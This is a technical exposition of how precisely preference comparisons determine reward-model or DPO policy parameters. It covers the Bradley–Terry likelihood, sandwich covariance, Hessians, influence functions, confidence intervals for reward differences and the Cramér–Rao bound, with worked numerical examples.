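# How precisely preference comparisons determine a reward or policy: asymptotic covariance, Hessians and the choice of comparisons

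## Preference data and the parameters fitted to them

In a preference comparison, a judge sees a prompt and two responses and labels one response as preferred. Developers of language models collect these labels because people often find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. They then use the labels to fit either a *reward model*, which scores responses, or a *policy*, the language model that writes them. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human judgements on the output of many language models. The prompt is a question about who the president of South Africa is. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The judge preferred GPT-4's answer.

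Many comparisons are closer than that. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, reports that labellers agreed 72.6% of the time. A second round of labelling would therefore produce some different labels, and fitting to them would produce different parameters. A developer who knows how far the parameters would move can tell how much of a fitted model to attribute to the judges' preferences and how much to chance, and can start to work out which comparisons are worth paying for.

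### From a reward difference to a probability

Fitting anything to labels takes an assumption about how a judge's choice depends on quality. The usual assumption gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a single number, its reward $r(x,y)$, and lets the choice depend only on the *reward difference*

$$u = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2).$$

Under the *Bradley–Terry model*, the judge prefers the first response with probability $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $u$ is the first response's reward minus the second's. This probability is 50% when the rewards are equal, 73% when $u = 1$, and 95% when $u = 3$. Equivalently, $u$ is the log odds that the judge prefers the first response.

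Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace the Bradley–Terry model to Ernst Zermelo's work on chess in 1928. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952. One argument for it, from 1955, is based on the requirement that odds multiply along a chain. If A beats B at 2 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, then A should beat C at 6 to 1, and only the Bradley–Terry form has this property. The main alternative, the Thurstone–Mosteller model, uses the normal curve instead of the logistic one, and the two models usually give very similar fits.

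*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) interprets the randomness in human choices as variation in annotators' biases. Each response has a fixed utility, each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and the annotator picks the response with the larger total. If the differences between biases follow a standard logistic distribution, the choice probabilities are exactly those of the Bradley–Terry model. This condition is strong and is not guaranteed to hold. No set of rewards in the model can reproduce cyclic preferences, where A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

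### The preference loss and its gradient

Let the rewards depend on a vector of parameters $\theta$, and write $t=1$ if the judge chose the first response and $t=0$ otherwise. The *preference loss* is the average negative log-likelihood of the labels:

$$L_n(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[t_i\log\sigma(u_i) + (1-t_i)\log\big(1-\sigma(u_i)\big)\Big].$$

Minimising it is maximum likelihood estimation: the fit picks the parameters under which the observed labels were most probable.

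A gradient lists, for each parameter, how fast some quantity rises as that parameter increases. The gradient of the reward difference, $g = \nabla_\theta u$, matters so much in what comes later that it needs a name of its own, the *gradient difference*. It is the direction in parameter space that a comparison probes. The gradient of the loss on one comparison is then

$$\big(\sigma(u) - t\big)\,g,$$

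a prediction error times a direction. Suppose the current parameters imply a 90% chance that the first response wins. If it does win, the error is −0.1 and the label barely shifts the fit. If it loses, the error is 0.9, a pull nine times as strong. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a university course, sums this up as surprise driving learning.

The simplest reward is linear, $r_\theta(x,y) = \theta^\top\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ is a list of features of the prompt and response. Then $u = \theta^\top[\phi(x,y_1) - \phi(x,y_2)]$, and $g$ is the difference between the two feature lists for every $\theta$. Fitting the reward becomes logistic regression with the feature differences as predictors.

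The regression has no intercept because a non-zero intercept $b$ would make a response's chance of winning depend on whether it is listed first. With an intercept, the first response would win with probability $\sigma(b+\theta^\top g)$. If the two responses were swapped, the other one would be first and would win with probability $\sigma(b-\theta^\top g)$. These two probabilities must add up to one because they describe the same comparison, and they do so only if $b=0$.

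In a language model, $\phi$ typically comes from the network's internal state. Liu and colleagues give its dimension as 4,096 for LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for the largest GPT-3. Developers usually train the whole network rather than only the final weights $\theta$ on fixed features. The reward is then no longer linear in its parameters, and $g$ changes with them.

### Scores, reward models and policies

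The same loss is used to fit three different kinds of parameters. On Arena, a website where visitors vote between answers from two anonymous language models, the parameters are one score per model. Arena (2026) listed 427 models and 9,241,799 votes on its text leaderboard on 22 November 2026, and Arena's *FAQ* states that a Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into ratings. Here $g$ has a 1 in the first model's position, a −1 in the second's, and zeros elsewhere.

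Gemini 4 Carbon led with a rating of 1,527, seven points ahead of Gemini 4 Argon. On the Elo scale used in chess and in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), one unit of $u$ equals $400/\log 10 \approx 174$ points. If the ratings are read on this scale, Carbon would win about 51 of 100 votes against Argon. A new set of votes could reverse such a small lead, so Arena reports a "rank spread" beside each score, showing the best and worst ranks the model could hold given the confidence intervals on every score.

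On average, a model on that leaderboard has appeared in about 43,000 votes. By contrast, Sun and colleagues point out that training data for a reward model typically compare each response only once, so $N$ responses come with $N/2$ comparisons, whereas estimating $N$ separate scores takes at least on the order of $N\log N$. Separate scores would also provide no reward for a response nobody has compared yet. A reward model avoids both problems by computing every reward from shared parameters. InstructGPT's reward model was a language model with 6 billion parameters that output a single number, and its dataset covered 33,000 training prompts.

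*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which applies the preference loss to the policy itself, without a separate reward model. This is possible because a policy implies a reward, which can be derived from the objective that the policy is meant to maximise.

### The reward implicit in a policy

Write $\pi(y\mid x)$ for the probability that a policy gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. The *value objective* is

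$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r^*(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Here $\rho$ is the distribution of prompts, $r^*$ is the true reward underlying the judges' labels, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a reference policy, usually the model before preference training. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over prompts and over responses drawn from $\pi$. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they move apart. The coefficient $\beta>0$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

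Take any reward $r$ in place of $r^*$ and fix one prompt. Define

$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting this into the objective for that prompt gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big] = \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_r\big).$$

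Only the last term depends on $\pi$, and it vanishes at $\pi=\pi_r$, so $\pi_r$ is the best policy for the reward $r$. Taking logarithms in its definition and solving for the reward yields

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The awkward term $\beta\log Z(x)$, a sum over every possible response, is the same for both responses to a prompt. It drops out of the reward difference. What remains, $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, is the *implicit reward* of a policy with parameters $\theta$, and DPO minimises the preference loss with

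$$u = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}, \qquad g = \beta\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x)\big].$$

Suppose $\beta=0.1$ and a policy doubles the reference probability of the first response and halves that of the second. Then $u = 0.1\times\log 4 \approx 0.14$, which gives a predicted 53% chance that the first response is preferred. For a prediction of 73%, the policy would have to increase the reference ratio of the first response's probability to the second's by a factor of $e^{10}$, about 22,000.

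DPO derives the form of the reward from $J$ but minimises the preference loss. Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, stress that these two objectives are not automatically aligned when the number of labels is finite. How much an error in $\theta$ lowers $J$ depends on the curvature of $J$, which is separate from how well the labels determine $\theta$.

### What the labels leave undetermined

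The cancellation that removed $Z(x)$ also removes any other term that depends only on the prompt. Replacing $r(x,y)$ by $r(x,y)+f(x)$, for any function $f$, leaves every reward difference and every predicted probability unchanged. Rafailov and colleagues prove that the best policy is unchanged too, because the factor $e^{f(x)/\beta}$ appears in both the numerator and $Z(x)$.

If some change in $\theta$ leaves every $u$ unchanged, the loss is flat in that direction and infinitely many parameter values minimise it. This is a problem for an analysis of the parameters, because how far the minimum would move is undefined until a rule selects one of those values. In a linear reward, the coefficient of prompt length is as undetermined as the constant, since both responses share the prompt and that entry of $g$ is always zero.

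The rule is called a *normalisation*, and it differs between projects. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of the French arena Compar:IA, shifts the fitted scores so that they sum to zero. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* fixes one reference model's rating at zero. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) list both as common choices in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. OpenAI added a constant to InstructGPT's reward model so that answers written by labellers scored zero on average. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), TRL, a software library for training language models, has an option that penalises a non-zero mean reward during the fit. DPO needs no extra rule, because the probabilities $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ must sum to one, which selects the reward for which $Z(x)=1$.

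The choice of normalization affects what an error bar on a single score means. If one model's score is fixed at zero, that score has no uncertainty, and the error bar on every other score includes that model's noise as well as its own. Differences between scores, and their error bars, don't depend on the choice.

When rewards are fitted with the Bradley–Terry loss, their offset is arbitrary but their scale is not. Doubling every reward changes a predicted preference of 73% to 88%, and enough labels make it possible to distinguish the two. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* describes both the scale and the offset of raw rewards as arbitrary, but for rewards fitted with this loss, that is true only of the offset.

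### Curvature and the ellipse of uncertainty

Suppose a developer uses 1,000 comparisons to learn whether judges like long responses ($\theta_1$) and whether they like headings ($\theta_2$), with each feature either present or absent. Long responses tend to have headings, so 900 of the comparisons are between a long response with headings and a short one without, which gives $g=(1,1)$ and $u=\theta_1+\theta_2$. The other 100 are between a long response without headings and a short one with them, which gives $g=(1,-1)$ and $u=\theta_1-\theta_2$. If the judges care about neither feature, the true parameters are $(0,0)$ and every label is a fair coin toss.

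The estimate of $\theta_1+\theta_2$ is the log odds of the share of wins among the 900 labels. When the probability of a win is near one half, that share has a standard deviation of about 1/60, and log odds change four times as fast as the share, so the estimated sum has a standard deviation of about 0.067. By the same calculation, the estimate of $\theta_1-\theta_2$ from the remaining 100 labels has a standard deviation of 0.2, three times as large.

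Now imagine collecting all 1,000 labels again and again, and plotting each fitted pair $(\theta_1,\theta_2)$ as a point. The points form an elongated cloud, roughly an ellipse, narrow in the direction where both parameters rise together and long where one rises as the other falls. A *covariance matrix* records the shape of that ellipse:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.0111 & -0.0089\\ -0.0089 & 0.0111\end{pmatrix}.$$

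The diagonal entries are the variances of the two parameters, each of which has a standard deviation of 0.105. The negative off-diagonal entries mean a fit that overestimates the effect of length will tend to underestimate the effect of headings.

The *Hessian* is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and it measures curvature: how quickly the loss climbs as the parameters leave the minimum. For the expected loss in this example it is

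$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & 0.20\\ 0.20 & 0.25\end{pmatrix}.$$

Raising both parameters by 0.2 increases the loss by about 0.018, while raising one and lowering the other by the same amount increases it by 0.002. The loss curves nine times as sharply in the first direction, and the fitted parameters are spread a third as widely along it. Noise in the labels moves the minimum farther in directions where the loss curves less. Inverting $H$ and dividing by 1,000 gives exactly the covariance matrix above. This match depends on the labels being independent and following the Bradley–Terry model.

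Coin-toss arithmetic no longer works when there are many parameters and many kinds of comparison. The bootstrap can estimate the error instead, by repeatedly sampling the existing comparisons with replacement and refitting to each sample, which imitates collecting new data. *What Wins a Vote?* uses 1,000 such samples. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* refits its ratings 200 times and notes that the resulting intervals don't account for fresh responses, new training runs or a change of judge. Refitting a few hundred scores takes little computation, but a thousand refits of a network with billions of parameters would require a thousand training runs. Arena, then called LMArena, replaced the bootstrap with closed-form confidence intervals even for its leaderboard, which helped make its ranking software more than 30 times as fast. Closed-form intervals require a formula for the covariance,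 which exists because the error of a fit to many comparisons is approximately normal.

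## Why the estimation error becomes normal, and where the sandwich comes from

By the central limit theorem, the average of $n$ independent quantities with the same finite variance is approximately normal when $n$ is large, and its standard deviation shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. The theorem applies to the error in a fitted parameter, even though the parameter is not an average of the labels, because for large $n$ that error is very nearly a fixed matrix times an average of loss gradients, one per comparison.

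This argument covers every *M-estimator*, which is any estimate that minimises an average loss over the data. Examples include parameters fitted with the preference loss and the sample median, which minimises the average distance to the observations. Newey and McFadden, in *Large Sample Estimation and Hypothesis Testing*, trace the theory to Ronald Fisher, who outlined it for maximum likelihood in the 1920s. They credit Peter Huber with extending it in 1967, under weak conditions, to other estimators that optimise a sample average. Van der Vaart (2012), in *M–and Z-Estimators*, gives a standard textbook treatment.

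### From a tilted loss to a normal error

The loss on comparison $i$ is $\ell_i(\theta)$, and the expected loss $L(\theta)$ is its average over all the comparisons and labels that the same collection process could produce. The minimiser of $L$ is $\theta^*$. If the Bradley–Terry model holds for some parameter value, $\theta^*$ is that value. A developer cannot compute $L$, so they minimise $L_n$, the average loss over the $n$ comparisons they have collected, which gives the estimate $\hat\theta$.

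The gradient of $L_n$ is zero at $\hat\theta$. At $\theta^*$ it usually isn't, because a finite set of labels never matches the underlying probabilities exactly. A first-order Taylor expansion of the gradient around $\theta^*$ connects the two points:

$$0 = \nabla L_n(\hat\theta) \approx \nabla L_n(\theta^*) + \nabla^2 L_n(\theta^*)\,(\hat\theta - \theta^*).$$

The matrix $\nabla^2 L_n(\theta^*)$ is an average of $n$ second-derivative matrices, so by the law of large numbers it approaches its expected value, the *loss Hessian* $H = \nabla^2 L(\theta^*)$. Putting $H$ in its place and solving for the error gives

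$$\hat\theta - \theta^* \approx -H^{-1}\,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \nabla\ell_i(\theta^*).$$

Each gradient in the sum has mean zero, because the expected loss is flat at its minimum. Let $V$, the *score covariance*, be the covariance matrix of one such gradient. ("Score" is the statistician's word for the gradient of a log-likelihood.) By the central limit theorem, $\sqrt n$ times the average gradient approaches a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance $V$. Multiplying a normal vector with covariance $V$ by a matrix $A$ produces another normal vector, with covariance $AVA^\top$. Here $A=-H^{-1}$, which is symmetric, and so

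$$\sqrt n\,(\hat\theta-\theta^*) \;\to\; N\big(0,\; H^{-1}VH^{-1}\big).$$

This is the *sandwich covariance*, with $V$ between two copies of $H^{-1}$. Dividing it by $n$ gives the approximate covariance of $\hat\theta$. Slutsky's lemma lets us replace a random matrix with its limit inside a product. Van der Vaart (1995), in *Mathematische Statistiek*, states the lemma for matrices and their inverses as well as for single numbers.

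The expected loss is shaped like a bowl with its lowest point at $\theta^*$. Noise in a finite set of labels tilts the bowl, which moves the lowest point. $V$ describes how strong the tilt tends to be in each direction. $H^{-1}$ converts the tilt into a displacement, which is larger in directions where the bowl is shallower. Halving the curvature doubles the displacement and so quadruples the variance, which is why $H^{-1}$ appears twice in the sandwich.

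Doubling the loss function provides a quick check on the formula. The minimum does not move, so the covariance of the estimate should not change either. $H$ doubles and $V$ quadruples, so the sandwich stays the same. The inverse Hessian alone would be halved, so it can be the right covariance only for a loss with the right scale, such as a correct negative log-likelihood, for which $V=H$.

*A short note on Inference and Asymptotic Normality* (Duchi, 2024) bounds the remainder that the approximation leaves out. Under the usual conditions, this remainder shrinks almost as fast as $1/n$. A hundredfold increase in data therefore cuts the main error by a factor of 10 and the remainder by a factor of nearly 100.

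### Gradient and Hessian of the preference loss

The gradient of the loss on one comparison is the prediction error times the gradient difference, $\nabla\ell = (\sigma(u)-t)\,g$. Differentiating once more gives the Hessian:

$$\nabla^2\ell = \sigma'(u)\,gg^\top + (\sigma(u)-t)\,\nabla^2u, \qquad \sigma'(u) = \sigma(u)(1-\sigma(u)).$$

In the Hessian, $gg^\top$ is the matrix whose entry in row $j$ and column $k$ is $g_jg_k$. It has curvature only along $g$, so a comparison adds nothing to this part of the Hessian in directions that leave the reward difference between its two responses unchanged. The weight $\sigma'(u)$ is 0.25 when the two responses are equally good, 0.09 when one wins 90% of the time, and about 0.01 when one wins 99% of the time.

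The term with $\nabla^2u$ appears only if the reward is curved in its parameters. In a linear reward it is zero. In a neural network or a DPO policy it isn't, but it multiplies the prediction error $\sigma(u)-t$, which averages to zero for every comparison at $\theta^*$ if the Bradley–Terry model is correct. In that case

$$H = \mathbb E\big[\sigma'(u)\,gg^\top\big], \qquad V = \mathbb E\big[(\sigma(u)-t)^2\,gg^\top\big].$$

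With a wrong preference model, the curved term can survive the averaging and contribute to $H$.

Feng and colleagues prove a version of this result for policies fitted with DPO, assuming that some parameter value reproduces the true reward and allowing any distribution of response pairs. The fitted parameters are then asymptotically normal, and their covariance is at most a constant times the inverse of a weighted average of $\sigma(u)\sigma(-u)\,gg^\top$. Since $\sigma(-u)=1-\sigma(u)$, the factor in front of $gg^\top$ is again $\sigma'(u)$, which is also the variance of the label.

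### One pair compared 400 times

The smallest possible fit has a single parameter. Suppose 400 judges independently compare the same two responses, and the only unknown is the reward difference $u$ itself, so that $g=1$. If the first response wins with probability $p$, both $H$ and $V$ equal $p(1-p)$. The sandwich is $1/(p(1-p))$, and the variance of the estimate is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat u) \approx \frac{1}{n\,p(1-p)}.$$

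| Probability of a win, $p$ | Reward difference, $u$ | Standard deviation of the share of wins | Curvature, $p(1-p)$ | Standard error of $\hat u$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.025 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.015 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.005 | 0.0099 | 0.50 |

In the bottom row, the share of wins is the most predictable, but the reward difference is estimated least precisely. The average gradient is the gap between $p$ and the observed share, so the third column gives the typical size of the gradient. The fourth gives the curvature, and dividing the third column by the fourth gives the standard error. From $p=0.5$ to $p=0.99$, the gradient shrinks by a factor of about 5 and the curvature by a factor of about 25, so the standard error grows about fivefold.

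The exact estimate here is the log odds of the observed share, so we can compare its error directly with the linear approximation. Let $p=0.9$, and suppose the first response wins 366 of 400 comparisons, one standard deviation more than the expected 360. The exact error is $\log(366/34)-\log 9 = 0.179$, and the approximation gives $0.015/0.09 = 0.167$. With 354 wins, the exact error is −0.157 and the approximation gives −0.167. The distortion is much worse at $p=0.99$, where the second response wins only about four times in 400. If it never wins, which has a 1.8% chance of happening, $\hat u$ is infinite.

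If a DPO policy is free to fit this pair exactly, $u$ is $\beta$ times the log of the factor by which the policy changes the ratio of the two responses' probabilities. With $\beta=0.1$, a standard error of 0.10 in $u$ is a standard error of 1 in that log. So even with 400 labels on an evenly matched pair, the 95% interval for the policy's ratio would run from about a seventh of the fitted value to seven times it.

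### How far one label moves the fit

The approximate error is a sum, and each comparison contributes one term to it. Newey and McFadden call $-H^{-1}\nabla\ell_i(\theta^*)$ the *influence function*. Divided by $n$, it is roughly the effect of one observation on the estimate. For a preference label, the effect is

$$\frac1n\,(t-\sigma(u))\,H^{-1}g.$$

In the earlier example of length and headings, a label on one of the 900 comparisons with $g=(1,1)$ moves each of the two parameters by about 0.0011. A label on one of the 100 with $g=(1,-1)$ moves them by about 0.01 each, in opposite directions. Each of the rarer labels has about nine times the effect because fewer comparisons constrain the difference between the parameters than their sum.

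These small steps together produce the whole uncertainty ellipse. Each of the 900 common labels shifts $\theta_1+\theta_2$ up or down by 0.0022, and because the steps are independent, their sum has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{900}\times0.0022 \approx 0.067$. Each of the 100 rare labels shifts $\theta_1-\theta_2$ by 0.02, so their sum has a standard deviation of 0.2. Both match the standard deviations calculated directly from the log odds.

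### What each step requires

The Taylor expansion is accurate only near $\theta^*$, so $\hat\theta$ has to approach $\theta^*$ as comparisons accumulate. Many proofs need a separate argument for this property, called *consistency*. Hjort and Pollard (2011), in *Asymptotics for minimisers of convex processes*, show that when the loss is convex, a single argument proves both consistency and asymptotic normality. The preference loss is convex whenever the reward is linear in $\theta$. Their proof rescales distances from $\theta^*$ by a factor of $\sqrt n$. At that scale, the total loss minus its value at $\theta^*$ approaches a quadratic with a random linear term. If a convex function is higher everywhere on a sphere than at the centre, its minimum cannot lie outside the sphere, so the minimum of the actual loss has to be close to that of the quadratic.

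Neural networks have no such guarantee. Newey and McFadden point out that the standard consistency results apply to the global optimum, while many optimisation procedures may find only a local one. They recommend starting from several different points and keeping the best result, which takes little computation for a regression but a lot for a language model.

The minimum must also be unique and lie in the interior of the set of allowed parameters. A normalisation removes the ties that come from adding a constant to every reward. If the minimum lies on the boundary, the estimation error may not become normal. Suppose a developer requires the reward for length to be non-negative, and the judges are indifferent to length. In about half of all repetitions the unconstrained estimate would be negative, so the constrained estimate is exactly zero. The estimates then form a spike at zero together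 with half of a normal curve, and more data does not change that shape. Newey and McFadden work through the same effect for a mean that cannot be negative.

$H$ must be invertible, because otherwise the quadratic approximation to the loss is flat in some direction, and a small tilt in that direction can move the minimum arbitrarily far. The loss must also be smooth enough for its Hessian to be nearly constant between $\theta^*$ and $\hat\theta$. The logistic loss has derivatives of every order, so only the reward function can make the loss less smooth. The estimation error may still be asymptotically normal without this smoothness. For example, each term of the median's loss has a kink, but averaging over the population smooths the kinks away, and Hjort and Pollard use this to prove that the median is asymptotically normal. They credit Huber's 1967 paper with recognising the advantage of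 averaging before differentiating.

The central limit theorem also requires that the gradients have finite variance and that no single comparison dominate the sum. For a correctly specified logistic regression, Hjort and Pollard need only two conditions: the average Hessian must converge to an invertible limit, and the longest feature difference must become negligible relative to $\sqrt n$. The second condition prevents any single comparison from dominating and also makes the cubic term of the Taylor expansion vanish. The feature differences don't have to be random, so a developer can fix the list of comparisons in advance and the error still becomes normal.

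The basic theorem also assumes independent comparisons. If one judge's tastes affect several labels, the average gradient may still be approximately normal, but $V$ must include the covariances between those labels.

The formula also requires the optimiser to get close enough to the minimum. If training stops where the gradient of $L_n$ is $e$ instead of zero, the parameters are off by about $H^{-1}e$, so $e$ must be much smaller than $1/\sqrt n$, which is 0.0055 for 33,000 comparisons. Running the optimiser for longer can achieve this. Newey and McFadden prove that a single Newton step, which subtracts $[\nabla^2L_n]^{-1}\nabla L_n$ from the current parameters, also gives an estimator with the same asymptotic covariance as the exact minimiser, if the starting point is within a distance of order $1/\sqrt n$ of $\theta^*$. Stopping early on purpose, to avoid overfitting, gives a different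 estimator, and the sandwich for the exact minimum does not describe its error.

The analysis above keeps the number of parameters fixed while $n$ grows. This fits leaderboards poorly, since new models keep arriving along with new votes. According to Fang and colleagues, Simons and Yao used an explicit approximation to the inverse Hessian to prove in 1999 that Bradley–Terry scores are asymptotically normal when every item is compared with every other. Irregular patterns of comparison are much harder to handle, though later work has covered many of them. *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (2025) adds a fixed number of covariates to a model in which the number of scores grows. The proof extends the Taylor expansion by further terms, and normality requires stronger conditions than consistency does.

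The $1/\sqrt n$ rate depends on noise in the labels. *Learning Parametric Distributions from Samples and Preferences* (2025) studies how to estimate a distribution from samples and preferences between them. Adding the preferences lowers the asymptotic variance of an M-estimator. If the preferences are deterministic, an estimator that enforces every constraint they imply has an error that shrinks like $1/n$.

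### An error bar for a reward difference

$H$ and $V$ both depend on $\theta^*$, which the developer does not know. The usual solution is to evaluate them at the fitted parameters, replacing each expectation with an average over the data:

$$\hat H = \nabla^2L_n(\hat\theta), \qquad \hat V = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\nabla\ell_i(\hat\theta)\,\nabla\ell_i(\hat\theta)^\top, \qquad \widehat{\mathrm{Cov}}(\hat\theta) = \frac1n\,\hat H^{-1}\hat V\hat H^{-1}.$$

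Duchi proves that $\hat H^{-1}\hat V\hat H^{-1}$ converges to the true sandwich, and names Halbert White's 1980 article on regression as the best-known study of this estimator. The error can therefore be estimated from one fit, without a bootstrap. For a linear reward with 4,096 features, $\hat H$ has about 17 million entries, and an ordinary computer can invert it. For a network with 6 billion trainable parameters, it would have $3.6\times10^{19}$ entries, far too many to store.

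A single weight on a hidden feature seldom means much to anyone. What a developer usually wants to know is how certain the model is that one response is better than another. For a small error in the parameters, the error in the reward difference is

$$\hat u - u^* \approx g^\top(\hat\theta-\theta^*),$$

which is approximately normal with variance $g^\top\mathrm{Cov}(\hat\theta)\,g$. Replacing a function by its slope in this way is known as the *delta method*. With a linear reward the slope is constant, so this step adds no error. With a network, the developer evaluates $g$ at $\hat\theta$. A 95% interval is then

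$$\hat u \pm 1.96\sqrt{g^\top\,\widehat{\mathrm{Cov}}(\hat\theta)\,g}.$$

Applying $\sigma$ to both ends of the interval for $u$ gives an interval for the probability that a judge prefers the first response. For the pair with 400 labels, where the first response won 90% of the comparisons, the interval for $u$ runs from 1.87 to 2.52, and the interval for the probability runs from 87% to 93%.

The formula also works for comparisons that nobody has labelled. In the data on length and headings, the two responses always differed in both features. The covariance matrix still provides an error bar for a pair that differs only in length, on the assumption that the linear reward is correct:

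| Comparison | $g$ | Standard error of $\hat u$ | Standard error if the off-diagonal entries are ignored | 95% interval for the probability when $\hat u=0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long with headings against short without | $(1,1)$ | 0.067 | 0.149 | 47–53% |
| Long against short, both with headings | $(1,0)$ | 0.105 | 0.105 | 45–55% |
| Long without headings against short with | $(1,-1)$ | 0.200 | 0.149 | 40–60% |

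A developer who kept only the error bars of the individual parameters would overstate the uncertainty in the top row by a factor of more than two and understate it in the bottom row. The errors in the two parameters tend to cancel when one response has both features and to add up when the features are on opposite sides of a comparison.

Each of these intervals is for one reward difference chosen in advance. To cover every direction in parameter space at once, Duchi uses an ellipse whose size comes from the chi-square distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are parameters. At 95% confidence, it extends 1.96 standard errors from the estimate with one parameter, 2.45 with two, and about 65 with 4,096. Searching thousands of candidate responses for the one with the highest fitted reward involves many reward differences, and the selected response may rank first because of an error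 larger than 1.96 standard errors.

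## When the covariance is the inverse Hessian

The sandwich covariance contains two matrices, the loss Hessian $H$ and the score covariance $V$, but a developer often needs only one of them. If the labels are independent and the Bradley–Terry model is correct, the two are equal for the preference loss. One $H$ then cancels one $H^{-1}$, and the covariance of the fitted parameters is

$$\frac1n\,H^{-1}VH^{-1} = \frac1n\,H^{-1}.$$

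Statisticians call the identity $V=H$ the *information equality*.

### Why the two matrices are equal

Take one comparison in which the first response wins with probability $\sigma(u)$. The gradient of its loss is $(\sigma(u)-t)\,g$, so it contributes to $V$ the average of $(\sigma(u)-t)^2$ over the two possible labels, times $gg^\top$. That average is

$$\sigma(u)\,(1-\sigma(u))^2 + (1-\sigma(u))\,\sigma(u)^2 = \sigma(u)(1-\sigma(u)) = \sigma'(u).$$

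Averaging over comparisons gives $V=\mathbb E[\sigma'(u)\,gg^\top]$, which is also the formula for $H$ under a correct model. For example, if the first response wins 90% of the time, the squared error is 0.01 when it wins and 0.81 when it loses, so the average is 0.09. The slope of the logistic function where its value is 0.9 is also 0.09.

This proof uses a special property of the logistic function, but the information equality holds for every correctly specified likelihood. Write $p_\theta(t)$ for the probability of label $t$. Differentiating its negative logarithm twice gives

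$$-\nabla^2\log p_\theta(t) = \nabla\log p_\theta(t)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(t)^\top - \frac{\nabla^2p_\theta(t)}{p_\theta(t)}.$$

When we average over labels drawn from $p_\theta$, the last term becomes the sum of $\nabla^2p_\theta(t)$ over the possible labels. This sum is the second derivative of the total probability, which is always 1, so the term is zero. *FIT* (2022) gives the same proof for continuous outcomes, where the model must also be smooth enough for differentiation and integration to be swapped.

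The equality requires the model to give the right probability for each comparison, not just the right average over all comparisons. The judges can still have different tastes. If a new, randomly chosen judge supplies each label, the label is a Bernoulli variable whose mean is the average of the judges' probabilities, and its variance is $\sigma'(u)$ as long as that average equals $\sigma(u)$.

### The limit on precision

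The *Fisher information* is the covariance of one comparison's loss gradient when the labels come from the model. If the model is correct, this information equals both $V$ and $H$, and it limits how precise any estimate can be.

Suppose there is a single parameter $\theta$. Let $T$ be any unbiased estimator of it, and let $S$ be the gradient of the log-likelihood of all $n$ labels, which has mean zero and variance $nH$. The mean of $T$ is $\theta$, and differentiating that mean with respect to $\theta$ gives $\mathbb E[TS]=1$, so the covariance of $T$ and $S$ is 1. A squared covariance cannot exceed the product of the two variances, which gives the *Cramér–Rao bound*:

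$$\mathrm{Var}(T)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{nH}.$$

With several parameters, the bound for a reward difference with a constant gradient difference $g$ is $g^\top H^{-1}g/n$. The maximum likelihood estimate has this variance in large samples.

Maximum likelihood is not exactly unbiased, though. For a single pair, the estimate is infinite whenever one response wins every comparison, so it has no finite mean. The large-sample version of the bound instead covers *regular* estimators, for which $\sqrt n$ times the error has the same limiting distribution when the true parameter shifts by an amount of order $1/\sqrt n$. Jaroslav Hájek proved in 1970 that the limiting error of any regular estimator is a normal error with covariance $H^{-1}$ plus independent noise, which is zero for maximum likelihood.

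An irregular estimator can beat the bound at isolated points, but it does worse nearby. Suppose a developer with 400 labels on one pair reports a reward difference of zero whenever the maximum likelihood estimate is smaller in magnitude than $n^{-1/4}\approx0.22$. If the responses are equally good, this rule correctly reports zero 97% of the time. If the true difference is 0.2, it reports zero in 59% of repetitions, and its root-mean-square error is 0.17, compared with 0.10 for maximum likelihood.

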